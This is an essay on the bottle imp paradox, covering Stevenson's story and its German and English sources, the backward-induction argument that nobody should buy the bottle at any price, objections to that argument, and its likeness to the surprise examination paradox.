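# The bottle imp paradox: backward induction in Stevenson's story of the cursed bottle

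## Stevenson's story and the rules of the bottle

The bottle imp paradox is a puzzle about rational choice that takes its name and rules from Robert Louis Stevenson's short story "The Bottle Imp" (1891). A bottle holds an imp that grants its owner's wishes. Whoever dies owning the bottle goes to hell, and an owner can get rid of it only by selling it for less than he paid. It seems that nobody should buy it for one cent, because the buyer could never sell it again. But then nobody should buy it for two cents either, and the same reasoning rules out every higher price. Yet the bottle seems well worth buying at a high price. According to Futility Closet's *Hard Bargaining* (2009), a short statement of the puzzle on a website of curiosities, most people would think $1,000 a reasonable price for the use of a wish-granting genie.

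Stevenson's characters run into both halves of the puzzle. The details of his text matter because people who retell the story to explain the paradox tend to add rules he did not write.

### From many millions to two centimes

The hero of Stevenson's tale, later collected in *Island Nights' Entertainments*, is Keawe, a poor Hawaiian sailor. Walking among the great houses of San Francisco, he meets a rich, elderly and very gloomy man who offers to sell him the bottle that made his fortune. The devil first sold it to Prester John, the legendary Christian king, for many millions of dollars, and Napoleon and Captain Cook later owned it. The old man paid ninety dollars and could ask as much as $89.99, but Keawe has only fifty, so he sells it for that. The old man says he is sorry that Keawe has no more, since it "may raise you trouble in the future". He does not explain why, but the less a buyer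 pays, the fewer lower prices remain at which he can resell the bottle.

Keawe is cautious at first, saying that he can do without a house but not with being damned. The old man replies that he need only use the imp in moderation, sell the bottle to someone else and finish his life in comfort. This is the whole case for buying at a high price, but Keawe never quite decides to buy. He hands over his fifty dollars as an experiment, after the old man promises to cancel the bargain if the money does not return to his pocket at a wish. It does return, and the old man has him shown to the door. Keawe got this far because he envied the old man's house, but he wishes for a house of his own only after he is stuck with the bottle.

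Keawe gets the house through the deaths of his uncle and young cousin, which leave him land and exactly the sum the architect asks for. His shipmate Lopaka, who wants a schooner, has promised to buy the bottle if the wish comes true. He keeps his word even though a glimpse of the imp has terrified him. Stevenson does not give the price of this sale, but it must have been under fifty dollars.

Keawe is now free and rich. He becomes engaged to a young woman named Kokua, discovers the same night that he has leprosy, and sets out to find the bottle again. He traces it through a series of former owners in Honolulu, who have new houses and carriages and are contented, but grow uneasy when he hints at his business. As far as Keawe can see, they were right to buy the bottle, profit from it and sell it. The current owner is a young man, white as a corpse, who embezzled money from his store and bought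 the bottle for two cents to stay out of jail.

So Keawe can buy the bottle for one cent. He sees at once that he could never resell it, because he believes one cent is the *last price*, the smallest sum for which anyone can buy the bottle. He buys it anyway, to be cured and to marry Kokua. He is cured on the spot but takes no pleasure in it.

Kokua sees that the lowest possible price depends on the coinage. She dismisses the English farthing, worth about half a cent, because it allows only one more sale and that buyer "must be lost". The French centime, worth about a fifth of a cent, allows four more sales, at four, three, two and one centimes. The couple sail to Tahiti but find no buyers. Some people laugh at the offer of endless riches for four centimes, and others keep away because of the danger.

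Kokua then decides to take the curse on herself. Keawe would never knowingly sell to her, so she gives a poor old man four centimes to buy the bottle from her husband and then buys it from him for three. The old man acts out of kindness and even offers to keep the bottle himself. When Keawe finds out, he sends a drunken boatswain to buy the bottle from Kokua for two centimes, intending to buy it back for one. Each rescue needs a go-between and therefore two sales, so the two rescues together would have used all four sales that Kokua had counted.

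The last sale, for one centime, never happens. The boatswain finds that the bottle supplies rum and refuses to part with it. When Keawe warns him that its owner goes to hell, the boatswain replies, "I reckon I'm going anyway," and walks off with it towards the town, leaving Keawe and Kokua to live in peace.

### What the rules are

Most of the rules come from the old man's sales talk in San Francisco, and Keawe tests several of them within a few hours.

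1. The imp grants what the owner wishes for: love, fame, money, houses. Its power and protection end when the owner sells, but he keeps what he already has. Keawe still has his house after the sale to Lopaka, and his health after the sale in Tahiti.
2. The imp cannot prolong life. It can cure a disease, but no owner can wait for ever for a buyer.
3. Whoever dies before selling the bottle burns in hell for ever. Having owned it once and sold it carries no such penalty.
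4. The owner must sell at a loss. If he takes as much as he paid, or more, the bottle returns to him. Keawe checks this by selling it to a curio dealer for sixty dollars, and when he gets back to his ship it is already in his sea chest.
5. The buyer must pay in coined money. The old man mentions this as an afterthought, but together with the fourth rule it makes the series of sales finite. A person who pays *n* of the smallest coins leaves room for at most *n* − 1 later sales. When Keawe paid fifty dollars, or 5,000 cents, he left at most 4,999, counting in American money.
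6. An owner cannot abandon the bottle. Keawe leaves it in a gutter, and a moment later it is in his coat pocket. He cannot break it or draw its cork either.

Retellings often add that the bottle also comes back if it is given away. Stevenson never mentions a gift, but the addition is harmless and a fair inference from his requirement that the bottle be sold for coins.

Disclosure is a more serious matter. In Futility Closet's version the new buyer must understand the conditions, and many people who discuss the puzzle take this for one of Stevenson's rules. In his text it is closer to a courtesy than a requirement. The old man says it would not be fair to hide the drawback, and in Tahiti the couple feel they must explain the dangers. But the boatswain hears about hell only after he has bought the bottle, and the sale stands. Even the old man does not tell Keawe everything. He says there are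 two "bothers" about selling, names one (people think the offer is a joke), and breaks off before the other, presumably that the price cannot keep falling forever.

The puzzle still needs the stricter rule that sellers must disclose the terms. An owner who can keep quiet about them can always hope for an ignorant buyer, so what an informed buyer would do hardly matters. Futility Closet also stipulates that the imp cannot support prices below one cent, which sets a fixed last price and rules out Kokua's solution.

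### Older versions and the smallest coin

The falling price predates Stevenson's story. In a note to the story, he credits its "root idea" to an early nineteenth-century English play that the actor O. Smith had made popular. The idea, including the smallest coin, is older than the play.

The brothers Grimm printed a German legend under the title "Spiritus familiaris" in *Deutsche Sagen* (1816), their collection of local legends, and cited a book about the adventuress Courage as one of their sources. The spirit lives in a well-sealed little glass, looks somewhat like a spider and somewhat like a scorpion, and never stops moving. It brings treasure, friends and victory, but whoever keeps it until death must go to hell with it, and each owner can sell it only for less than he paid. The legend includes the reason for this pricing rule, which is to leave the spirit with one final owner, the one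 who bought it with the smallest coin. A soldier who had paid a crown for the glass tried something close to giving it away. He threw it at the previous owner's feet and hurried off, but found it in his pocket when he got home. Throwing it into the Danube also failed.

*The Sources of Stevenson's Bottle Imp* (1910), a short article by the literary scholar Joseph Warren Beach, traces the story from Germany to Stevenson. Friedrich de la Motte Fouqué, a German Romantic writer, wrote a long version. In it, a young German merchant in Venice buys the imp for five ducats from a Spanish captain who had paid ten. He sells it and gets it back more than once, and at last buys it by mistake for a heller, the smallest coin known. He then begs people to take it for half a heller, until they call him the crazy half-heller. A giant who has already sold himself to the devil rescues him. The giant sends him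 to a prince whose money has lost so much value that three of his coins exchange for one good one. The giant then buys the imp with one of the bad coins. Fouqué's tale thus contains both of the escapes in Stevenson's story, a coin worth less than the smallest coin and a buyer who is damned in any case.

An English translation of the tale came out in 1823, and Beach has little doubt that the playwright Richard Brinsley Peake worked from it. In Peake's 1828 melodrama, *The Bottle Imp*, the man who first sold the bottle is a necromancer. He ends up in a burning prison of the Inquisition, so desperate with thirst that he buys the bottle back for the least valuable coin in the world, and the fiend takes him at once. Beach sees Peake's tipsy soldier, who mistakes the bottle for a wine flask, as the model for the boatswain, and a pair of lovers who save each other as the model for the double sacrifice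 of Keawe and Kokua.

Stevenson changed how much people know when they buy the bottle cheaply. Fouqué's merchant pays his heller by mistake, and Peake's heroine buys the bottle to save her lover without knowing the risk. In Stevenson's story, Keawe pays a cent and Kokua three centimes, both fully aware of the terms. That change made the story useful to philosophers, since a mistaken purchase raises no question about what it is rational to do.

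### Backward induction and common knowledge

In 1983, Richard Sharvy presented the puzzle to philosophers in a one-page note in the journal *Philosophia*. Roy Sorensen and Traiger both discussed it there in 1986, Traiger in *The problem of the Bottle Imp*. The discussion relies on two ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

Backward induction means reasoning from the last possible step of a sequence back to the first, using conclusions about the later steps to settle each earlier one. Futility Closet's *The Penny Game* (2010) is a convenient example. Two players take turns removing coins from a pile. On each turn, a player may take one coin, and play continues, or two, and the game ends and the remaining coins vanish. Each player wants as many coins as possible. Suppose the pile holds four coins.

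With two coins left, the player whose turn it is does best to take both. With three left, a player who takes one gets only that coin, because the opponent then takes the other two, so it is better to take two. With four left, a player who takes one leaves three, and the opponent then takes two and ends the game, for the reason just given. Again the player gets one coin by taking one and two by taking two. The first player therefore takes two coins immediately.

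The reasoning does not depend on there being four coins. With a hundred on the table, the first player still takes two and destroys the other ninety-eight, although each player would have had fifty if both had kept taking one coin at a time.

The argument requires more than that the player making it be rational, in the sense of choosing what gets him most. With two coins left, his own rationality is enough. With three, he must also know that his opponent is rational, or he could not be sure that if he took one coin, the opponent would take the other two. With four, he must also know that his opponent knows he is rational. If he thought the opponent might misjudge him and take only one of the three remaining coins, he could take one now and two later, getting three coins instead of the two he would get by following the argument.

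Each additional coin adds another layer of this kind, so a pile of a hundred needs ninety-eight layers. Game theorists cover all the layers with one assumption, *common knowledge of rationality*, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

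## The argument that no one should buy at any price

Futility Closet rules out buying the bottle for one cent, then for two, and covers every higher price with "and so on". Stated in full, the argument has four premises.

1. There is a last price, say one cent, and everyone knows what it is.
2. No rational person buys the bottle at the last price.
3. At any higher price, a rational person buys only if resale is certain.
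4. Every possible buyer is rational, and this is common knowledge.

It follows that no one will buy the bottle at any price.

### From one cent to a thousand dollars

At one cent, the second premise is enough for a buyer to refuse without knowing anything about other people. A two-cent buyer could resell only for one cent. Because she knows that every potential buyer is rational, she knows they would all refuse, so she refuses too.

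Someone who buys the bottle for three cents could resell it for two cents or one. As before, no rational person would buy it for one cent. To rule out a sale at two cents, the three-cent buyer must know that other people are rational and that they know this about one another, because a rational person who hoped to resell the bottle to someone irrational for one cent might well pay two.

If nobody will buy at any price up to *n* cents, an owner who paid *n* + 1 can never sell, because he can ask for *n* at most. A rational person who realises this will not pay *n* + 1. Since nobody buys at one cent, nobody buys at two, three or any higher number of cents. But as with the coins in the penny game, each extra cent requires one more layer of knowledge about other people's knowledge, so a prospective buyer at *n* cents needs *n* − 1 layers. At $1,000, or 100,000 cents, that is 99,999 layers.

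Yet $1,000 seems a bargain. *Bottle Imp Paradox*, a short encyclopedia entry by Weisstein that follows the mathematician John Allen Paulos, explains this by saying that a next buyer can always be found at a reasonably large price. That is probably true for the person who pays $1,000, but it cannot be true for everyone after her. If people buy at some prices and not at others, there is a lowest price at which anyone buys, and whoever pays it has made a mistake because she cannot resell the bottle. If everyone knew that price in advance, nobody would pay it, the next price up would become the lowest, and the same reasoning would apply to that price. Buying at $1,000 still seems reasonable because nobody knows at what price the buying will stop.

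The puzzle also looks like a problem about vagueness. *The Soritical Centipede* treats the backward-induction argument in the centipede game, a close relative of the penny game, as an instance of the sorites paradox. In the sorites, removing one grain never seems to make a heap stop being a heap, yet removing enough of them does. Similarly, one cent more or less never seems to decide whether a price is reasonable. But the bottle has a definite worst price, and each step up from it comes with a reason, so anyone who thinks $1,000 is a reasonable price still has to find a fault in the premises.

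### Smaller coins and changing exchange rates

Kokua's centime adds four prices below one cent, so the argument starts from one centime instead. The steps are the same, but at five centimes to the cent, someone buying at $1,000 needs 499,999 layers of knowledge. The argument works with any smallest coin, as long as people know which coin it is.

If money is endlessly divisible, the induction has no first step, because the price can always go lower and no buyer is certain to be stuck with the bottle. This does not by itself make buying rational. If everyone expects everyone else to refuse, no buyer could resell, and each person is right to refuse. If everyone expects the bottle to go on selling, each time for half the previous price, each buyer can resell and is right to buy. Both sets of expectations are self-fulfilling, and rationality alone does not favour either.

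Lescanne (2013), in *A simple case of rationality of escalation*, rejects the method of extending a result from finite versions of a game to the infinite one, because what holds for every finite version may fail for the infinite one. For the bottle, this method would mean fixing a smallest coin, showing that nobody buys, and then letting the coin shrink to nothing. In Lescanne's example, two players take turns, and each may stop or continue. Whoever stops gets nothing and the other player gets one. It is stable for either player always to continue while the other always stops. A player who cannot tell which pattern the other is following may rationally continue, and if both keep doing so, the game never ends.

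Even if money were infinitely divisible, buyers could run out and somebody might be the last owner, but the induction needs a limit that people can reason from. If everyone knew the last day on which the bottle could change hands, and each sale took at least a minute, a buyer in the final minute of that day could not resell it, and the argument could start from there.

Sorensen (1999), in *Infinite “Backward” Induction Arguments*, presents arguments of this family that run forward in time instead of starting at the end, and that eliminate infinitely many alternatives. He thinks they are a problem for solutions that focus on common knowledge. They do not restore the argument against buying the bottle, which still needs some buyer who would refuse whatever other people did.

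Changing exchange rates could also keep the sales going. Suppose an owner paid two cents, and the centime then falls to twenty to the cent. He sells the bottle at a loss for thirty centimes, which is worth one and a half cents. Later the centime recovers to five to the cent. The new owner can now ask for five cents, because that is twenty-five centimes and he paid thirty. Both owners have sold at a loss, yet the price has risen from two cents to five. If the exchange rate kept swinging like this, the sales could go on for ever.

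Whether the imp would allow this depends on what "at a loss" means. In Stevenson's story, Keawe pays one cent and sells for four centimes, and the sale stands, so a loss is measured by the coins' value, not their number. Stevenson does not say whether to measure the earlier payment at its value on the day of purchase or on the day of resale. If the day of purchase counts, the five-cent sale fails, because the seller gave only one and a half cents' worth for the bottle. Even then, a coin that kept losing value would have much the same effect as divisible money. On either reading, an owner waiting for the currency to move can hope to sell but has no guarantee. The argument avoids these problems only if we stipulate a fixed last price.

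### Who would buy at the last price?

Keawe intends to buy the bottle for one centime to free Kokua, knowing that he can never resell it. The boatswain expects to go to hell with or without the bottle, so he thinks owning it makes him no worse off. Neither is irrational in the argument's sense, though they want or expect unusual things.

A defender of the argument can narrow the premise to people who put their own escape from hell above everything else and believe they still have a chance of it. Such people refuse at the last price. But the argument then works only if everyone is like this and that fact is common knowledge, which is a strong claim about people's affections and religious beliefs.

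A single exception can undermine the argument. If everybody knows of one man who would pay a cent for the bottle, anyone who paid more can sell to him, whether they paid two cents or $1,000, because an owner may drop the price as far as he likes. There is only one bottle, so one such man is enough for everyone, provided he is alive and within reach. Such buyers can also be rare. If one stranger in a thousand would buy, an owner who asked 5,000 people at random would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. Keawe and Kokua found no buyer when they asked openly in Tahiti, so an owner might reasonably worry that the real proportion is smaller.

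### Must resale be certain?

People risk terrible losses for moderate gains whenever they get into a car. If being stuck with the bottle were a very bad but finite loss, someone buying it for $1,000 could accept a small chance of that, and it would be unreasonable to demand certainty of reselling it. The loss is finite in Weisstein's version, where an owner who fails to sell suffers torment for the rest of his days, but Stevenson's hell lasts forever. If that makes the loss infinite, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs any finite gain, because a billionth of an infinite loss is still infinite.

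I think this defence proves too much.

The imp cannot prolong life, so any buyer might die before reselling the bottle. Buying at $1,000 therefore carries some risk of hell even if others are ready to pay $999. Someone unwilling to take any such risk should refuse at any price, without needing backward induction. Someone who thinks refusing might also lead to hell, however improbably, faces an infinite expected loss either way, so expected loss cannot rank the choices. They could still choose whichever made hell less likely, which doesn't require backward induction either.

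The induction also works with a weaker premise, that a rational person refuses a bottle she is certain to be stuck with. This requires only that the loss be greater than the gain. Given the other three premises, a two-cent buyer knows that she cannot resell, so she faces a certain loss rather than a risk. *Robert Louis Stevenson's Bottle Imp* (Kukushkin, 2015) treats the story as a simple model of a financial pyramid, in which a person who joins gains if somebody takes his place and loses otherwise. With a finite number of steps and no chance of rescue, rational people refuse at every step, and the reasoning does not require an infinite loss.

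### Doubts about other buyers

A buyer can be certain about resale only by being certain about other people. Common knowledge of rationality would provide that certainty, but the argument needs less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri showed that players will follow backward induction if each is rational, knows the game, and knows whatever the next player to move knows. For the bottle, this requires a finite number of layers of knowledge, but at $1,000 there are still 99,999 of them. A buyer who doubts any layer has some reason to hope for a resale.

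She also has evidence for her doubts, because everyone after Prester John gets the offer from somebody who has already bought the bottle. If all four premises were true, there would be no such person. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out the game theorist Robert Aumann's theorem that, in a natural class of games, common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome. For the bottle, that outcome is that nobody buys it from the devil. What a rational person should do after someone has bought it is a separate question. The economist Ken Binmore argued that after a departure from backward induction, rational players would not necessarily go back to it.

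The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden developed this kind of objection in 1989, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the players know the number of rounds, backward induction implies that they should defect in the last round, therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

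Pettit and Sugden found this implausible. A player who cooperates in the first round has shown that he is not following the induction, so his opponent may expect more cooperation and cooperate in return, at least for a while. The first player can foresee that response, which gives him a reason to cooperate in the first round. In *Grappling With the Centipede*, Rabinowicz (1998) states the standard objection that backward induction requires players to remain confident in one another's future rationality even at points they could reach only through irrational play.

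This may not apply to the bottle, because the prisoner's cooperation matters because he will move again, whereas a seller who has got rid of the bottle normally has no further part to play. *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim and Brunnschweiler, 2022) illustrates the difference with a three-move game. If the first mover stops, he gets 2 and the second mover gets 0. If he continues, she can stop, which gives him 1 and her 3, or let him make the last move. If he then stops, he gets 4 and she gets 2. If he continues, he gets 3 and she gets 5.

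Backward induction implies that everyone stops. But if the same person makes the first and last moves, and he continues on the first, the second mover may suspect that he will continue again. If she thinks the chance of that is at least one in three, continuing is at least as good for her as stopping. If a third person with the same payoffs as the first makes the last move instead, the first mover's choice is no longer evidence about what the last mover will do, so the second mover should stop.

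Asheim and Brunnschweiler prove that in games where each player moves only once and no relevant payoffs tie, backward induction follows from common belief that everyone is rational, treats every choice as possible, and holds independent beliefs about different people. Trading the bottle would be such a game if nobody could buy it twice, but Stevenson's story has no such rule, and Keawe buys it twice.

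The weak point is the assumption of independence. The same paper shows that without it, the second mover may take the first player's surprising move as a sign of what the third will do, and may rationally continue. A buyer of the bottle is often in that position, as Keawe is in Honolulu. It would be strange for him to learn nothing from the string of former owners about what other people there might do. Pettit and Sugden's original objection does not apply to a bottle that each person buys once, but a similar objection does if people reasonably treat past buyers as a sample of future ones.

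In defense of backward induction, J. Howard Sobel's *Backward-Induction Arguments* (1993) interprets the assumptions about rationality and information subjunctively, so that they cover what players would do and expect even after moves they never make. This restores the argument for ideal players, but Sobel stresses that its implications for ordinary, imperfect ones are limited. Broome and Rabinowicz's *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) also holds that the argument is valid for that game. Even if the argument is valid, a buyer must still consider whether the people around her fit its assumptions.

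*King of the Hill* (Dufwenberg and Van Essen, 2016) describes an experiment which suggests that many people do not follow backward induction. Students stood in an imaginary line, and each had one turn to charge a hill or stay idle. Staying idle ended the game. A player who finished as king got $8, a king dethroned by the next player got nothing, and everyone else got $4. The last player should charge, so the one before should stay idle, so the one before that should charge, and so on up the line.

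With two players, 33 of 38 students gave the backward-induction answer for every position in the line. With three players only 5 of 21 did, and with four players 4 of 21. After practice on the two-player game, these last two figures rose to 10 of 17 and 9 of 21. A person therefore has good reason to doubt that strangers will follow thousands of steps of such reasoning. But strangers who don't follow it would not necessarily buy the bottle. Across the experiment, most of those who departed from the prediction in the longer games played safe and charged only in the last position, where nobody could dethrone them. Playing safe in this way is equivalent to refusing the bottle.

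### What the argument cannot do without

The argument requires a known end to the sales, such as a lowest possible price, and that everyone would refuse to buy at that point. Buyers need only refuse a certain loss, so the loss doesn't have to be infinite and they don't have to avoid all risk. The argument also doesn't require unlimited common knowledge, because a buyer at *n* cents needs only *n* − 1 layers of knowledge about how later buyers would reason.

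The argument requires certainty in those layers, and that certainty has to hold even after a buyer sees that somebody has already bought the bottle. If she thinks a resale is unlikely but possible, the weaker premise about certain loss no longer implies that she should refuse. She has to weigh the chance of selling against what she stands to gain and lose, and at $1,000, with tens of thousands of lower prices still available, that chance may be good.

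## The bottle and the surprise examination

The case against buying the bottle has the same structure as a better-known puzzle, the surprise examination, also called the prediction paradox. A teacher whose class meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday announces a surprise test for next week. A test is a surprise if the students cannot know beforehand which day it will be. One student argues that such a test is impossible. If it had not come by Thursday, the class would know it was coming on Friday, so a Friday test could not be a surprise. If Monday had passed without a test, then on Tuesday they would know it was coming on Wednesday, because Friday is ruled out. That leaves only Monday, so on Sunday they would know the test was coming the next day. The students stop worrying, and the teacher surprises them with a test on Wednesday.

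According to Sorensen's doctoral dissertation, *Moore's Problem and the Prediction Paradox* (1982), the surprise examination puzzle first appeared in a philosophy journal in 1948, when D. J. O'Connor described a military commander who announces an unexpected blackout exercise. O'Connor accepted the argument that the exercise could not take place. Michael Scriven, writing in 1951, seems to have been the first to acknowledge that it could. In *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox* (1998), Chow counted nearly a hundred papers on the puzzle and found no agreement about its solution.

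The underlying pattern of reasoning is much older. Sorensen's entry *Epistemic Paradoxes* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to German folktales dating back to 1756, sixty years before the Grimms printed their legend of the spirit in the glass.

### The two arguments side by side

| | Surprise test | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Last case | On Thursday the class would expect a Friday test | A buyer at one cent could never resell |
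| One step back | Friday is out, so on Tuesday they would expect a Wednesday test | Nobody pays one cent, so a buyer at two cents could never resell |
| Two steps back | Wednesday is out too, so on Sunday they would expect a Monday test | Nobody pays two cents either, so a buyer at three cents could never resell |
| Conclusion | There can be no surprise test | No rational person buys at any price |

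Both arguments also rely on layers of knowledge about knowledge. To rule out Monday, the students must know on Sunday that on Tuesday they will know that on Thursday they will still know what the teacher announced. Each extra day adds a layer to the students' argument, as each extra cent does to the buyer's. But the students reason about what they themselves will know at different times, while the buyer reasons about what different people know about one another.

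Sorensen invented a version of the examination without this difference, and Chow retells it. Five students, Art, Bob, Carl, Don and Eric, stand in a line so that each can see the backs of those whose names come earlier in the alphabet. The teacher sticks a gold star on one back and silver stars on the other four. She announces that whoever has the gold star must take a test and will not know it until the line breaks up. If Eric had the gold star, he would see four silver ones and know, so he does not have it. If Don had it, he would see three silver stars, rule out Eric and know. The same reasoning rules out Carl, then Bob, then Art. The students don't have to remember anything or wait for a later day. Don reasons about Eric much as a two-cent buyer reasons about a one-cent buyer.

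### An announcement and a sale

Even in this version, the students rely on what the teacher has told them. On Thursday, they expect a test on Friday only because she promised one. Nobody promises the bottle's buyers anything. A person who refuses to pay one cent for the bottle relies on its rules and the coinage, and she would be just as certain if nobody had said anything about who would buy it next.

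The two arguments also differ in what happens when people believe them. Students who are convinced that no test can take place will not expect one on any day, so whatever day the teacher picks will surprise them, and their conclusion will be wrong. The conclusion about the bottle, by contrast, is self-fulfilling. If everyone is convinced that nobody will buy the bottle, an owner cannot sell it, and everyone is right to refuse it.

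Because the Wednesday test surprises the students, their reasoning must contain a mistake, even if nobody can say where. A sale of the bottle does not prove that the argument against buying it is mistaken, since the buyer may have been foolish, drunk, or in love like Keawe. Even a buyer who resells at once and lives happily may just have been lucky, so a good outcome does not show that the purchase was reasonable.

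### From *Philosophia* to *Blindspots*

The likeness between the two puzzles recurs throughout the small literature on the bottle. After Sharvy's one-page note of 1983, *Philosophia* printed three papers on the bottle back to back in 1986. These were, in order, Sorensen's four-page *The Bottle Imp and the Prediction paradox*, a two-page paper by Traiger, and Wreen's eighteen-page *Passing the bottle*. Sorensen published *The bottle imp and the prediction paradox, II* in 1987. Chow's bibliography of the surprise examination, which he meant to be exhaustive, includes Wreen's paper and both of Sorensen's, but not Sharvy's note or Traiger's paper.

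Sorensen's solution to the surprise examination, in his book *Blindspots* (1988), starts from a sentence that interested the philosopher G. E. Moore: "It is raining but I do not believe it." The sentence can be true, since people often do not believe it is raining when it is. But the speaker cannot rationally believe the whole sentence, because if he believes that it is raining, the second half is false. His neighbour can rationally believe both that it is raining and that the speaker does not believe it.

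A proposition of this kind is a *blindspot*. It is consistent and may be true, but a given person cannot rationally accept or know it. In his dissertation, Sorensen says roughly that certain people cannot know it at certain times. So a blindspot for one person need not be one for another, or for the same person on another day.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the teacher's announcement means that either the test is on Monday and the students do not know it before Monday, or it is on Wednesday and they do not know it before Wednesday, or it is on Friday and they do not know it before Friday. Each alternative is a blindspot for the students before its day, but the announcement as a whole is not. On Sunday the students can know that one of the alternatives is true without knowing which.

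If there has been no test by Thursday, the only remaining alternative is that the test is on Friday and the students do not know it. The teacher's colleagues can know this, but the students cannot, because knowing that the test is on Friday would make the second part false. So on Thursday the students can no longer know that the announcement is true, although they have forgotten nothing and the teacher has given them no sign of being unreliable. They therefore cannot use the announcement to work out that the test is on Friday. A Friday test could surprise them, so the elimination fails at its first step.

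One might object that the students could keep believing there will be a test and give up only the claim that it will be a surprise. They would then expect the Friday test, and the teacher would have been wrong. The blindspot shows that they cannot know both claims, but not which one to drop. Sorensen's defender can reply that both claims rest on the teacher's word. Once the students have to doubt one, they have no obvious reason to trust the other, and a student who seriously doubts whether there will be a test does not know that there will be one.

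### Whether a blindspot stops the buyer

At one cent, a buyer needs to know that if she pays this price she can never resell the bottle. She can know this as well as anyone else can, because it is a fact about coins and not about her own ignorance. The student can no longer rely on his premise on Thursday, because part of that premise is that he will not know the date of the examination. The buyer does not have this problem, so her reasoning holds.

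Adding an announcement would not change this. Suppose a reliable fortune-teller tells a group of traders that one of them will buy the bottle and fail to resell it, without foreseeing this. Like the teacher's announcement, the prediction consists of alternatives, in this case one for each price. The students cannot know that the Friday alternative is true, but it still could be. The one-cent alternative, however, is false for anyone who understands the rules, because she would foresee being unable to resell the bottle. She can also refuse to buy it, whereas the students cannot stop the teacher from giving a test.

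Blindspots do occur at higher prices. Suppose a rational woman pays five dollars for the bottle because she intends to resell it, but nobody will ever buy it from her. A bystander might know all this, but she cannot, because paying would not be rational if she knew that nobody would buy. So if a rational person with ordinary wishes ever gets stuck with the bottle, she could not have known when she bought it that she would be stuck.

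This describes how a rational buyer could get into trouble, but it does not show that any such buyers exist. The argument against buying is meant to prove that at every price she would have foreseen the trouble. To answer it, we need to find a premise in the argument that she could not know. At three cents she relies on the premise that two-cent buyers are rational and know that one-cent buyers are rational too. This premise is about what other people know rather than her own ignorance, and in principle she can know it. She may not in fact know it, but that would be because it is hard to tell how other people think, not because of the blindspot.

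Other people's blindspots could even help a buyer. Suppose she knows that nobody will pay one cent, and also knows a man who has not worked this out and would pay two. She can know both that nobody will pay one cent and that he does not know it, but he cannot know these two things together. She can therefore safely pay three cents and sell to him. Similarly, the teacher's colleagues can foresee the Friday test when the students cannot.

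A buyer who meets a previous buyer does lose a premise, as Pettit and Sugden's objection suggests, but only because her assumption that nobody would buy has turned out to be false, whereas the student on Thursday has to give up an announcement that may still turn out to be true.

### Objections to Sorensen's approach

Chow reports that in *Blindspots* Sorensen treated the surprise examination and the repeated prisoner's dilemma as really the same problem, and substantially revised his analysis of the examination as a result. Chow thinks they are different. If the number of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma is known, one can prove that both players defect in every round of any equilibrium, meaning any set of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. This result is counterintuitive but not contradictory, whereas the students' conclusion is contradicted by the test they then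 sit.

By this standard, the bottle belongs with the prisoner's dilemma. A world in which nobody buys it would be strange but not contradictory. I think Chow's distinction is right, and it explains why the blindspot does not carry over. In the examination argument we have to find a faulty step, and the step that rules out Friday is a good place to look. The corresponding step in the bottle argument, that nobody would buy at the lowest price, is the strongest one.

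Kim and Vasudevan, in *How to Expect a Surprising Exam*, raise a different objection, mainly to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine held that the students do not know the announcement is true, so a test on any day would be unforeseen. Kim and Vasudevan find it absurd that a test could surprise a student only if he did not accept what the teacher had told him. Sorensen's account is less exposed to this objection, because his students know on Sunday that the announcement is true. Still, if the test comes on Friday, it surprises them only because they no longer know that the announcement is true.

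Kim and Vasudevan's own solution uses probabilities. For them a test is a surprise if, when it comes, the student was fairly confident that there would be none that day. They prove that he can never coherently be certain of a surprise test, however long the term, but he can expect one. Suppose there are 30 classes, he thinks the test equally likely to be in any of them, and "fairly confident" means at least two-thirds sure. With three classes left, he thinks the chance of no test that day is two in three, which is just enough. With two left, it is only one in two. So a test in any of the first 28 classes would surprise him, and at the start of term he can be 93 per cent sure of a surprise. If the term had only three classes, he could be 33 per cent sure.

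A buyer at $1,000 likewise seems much safer than a buyer at three cents, but she cannot get her probabilities the way the student does. He can assume that the teacher will pick one of the days. She would have to assume that somebody will buy the bottle from her, and the conclusion of the argument is that nobody will.

### If the teacher draws lots

*To give a surprise exam, use game theory* (Sober 1998) compares the teacher and her class to the players of matching pennies. In that game, each player lays down a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player is easy to beat, so each does best to choose heads or tails at random. Sober argues that the teacher, too, should leave some chance of a test on the last day.

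Suppose the test will be at a lesson on Monday, Wednesday or Friday, and the students may guess once, the evening before a lesson, that it will be the next day. If the teacher picks each day with equal probability, they will be right one time in three, whichever day they guess. If she never picks Friday, they can choose between Monday and Wednesday and be right at least half the time. A Friday test will not surprise students who have saved their guess, but the possibility of one makes the other days harder to predict.

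The test can even be most likely on the last day, when it would surprise nobody. Chow describes an unpublished calculation by Karl Narveson, who measured surprise by how improbable the test seemed just before it came and found the probabilities that maximize the average surprise. For a five-day week, they are about 16, 17, 17, 18 and 32 per cent. If the test can fall only on Monday, Wednesday or Friday, his formula gives about 25, 27 and 47 per cent.

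The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that choosing the day at random has a flaw. If the teacher draws Friday and keeps to it, the test is not a surprise. If she excludes Friday for that reason, the students can work this out and exclude it too, and the original argument starts again. This is a good objection if she has promised that the test will certainly be a surprise, but it has less force if she only wants to surprise her class as often as she can and accepts that they will occasionally expect a Friday test.

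A buyer seems to have nothing to gain by randomising. Nobody is trying to guess what she will do, and it makes sense to toss a coin between two options only if they are equally good. At one cent, refusing is better than buying, so refusing for certain is better than tossing a coin. The two-cent buyer can work this out, and the induction continues as before.

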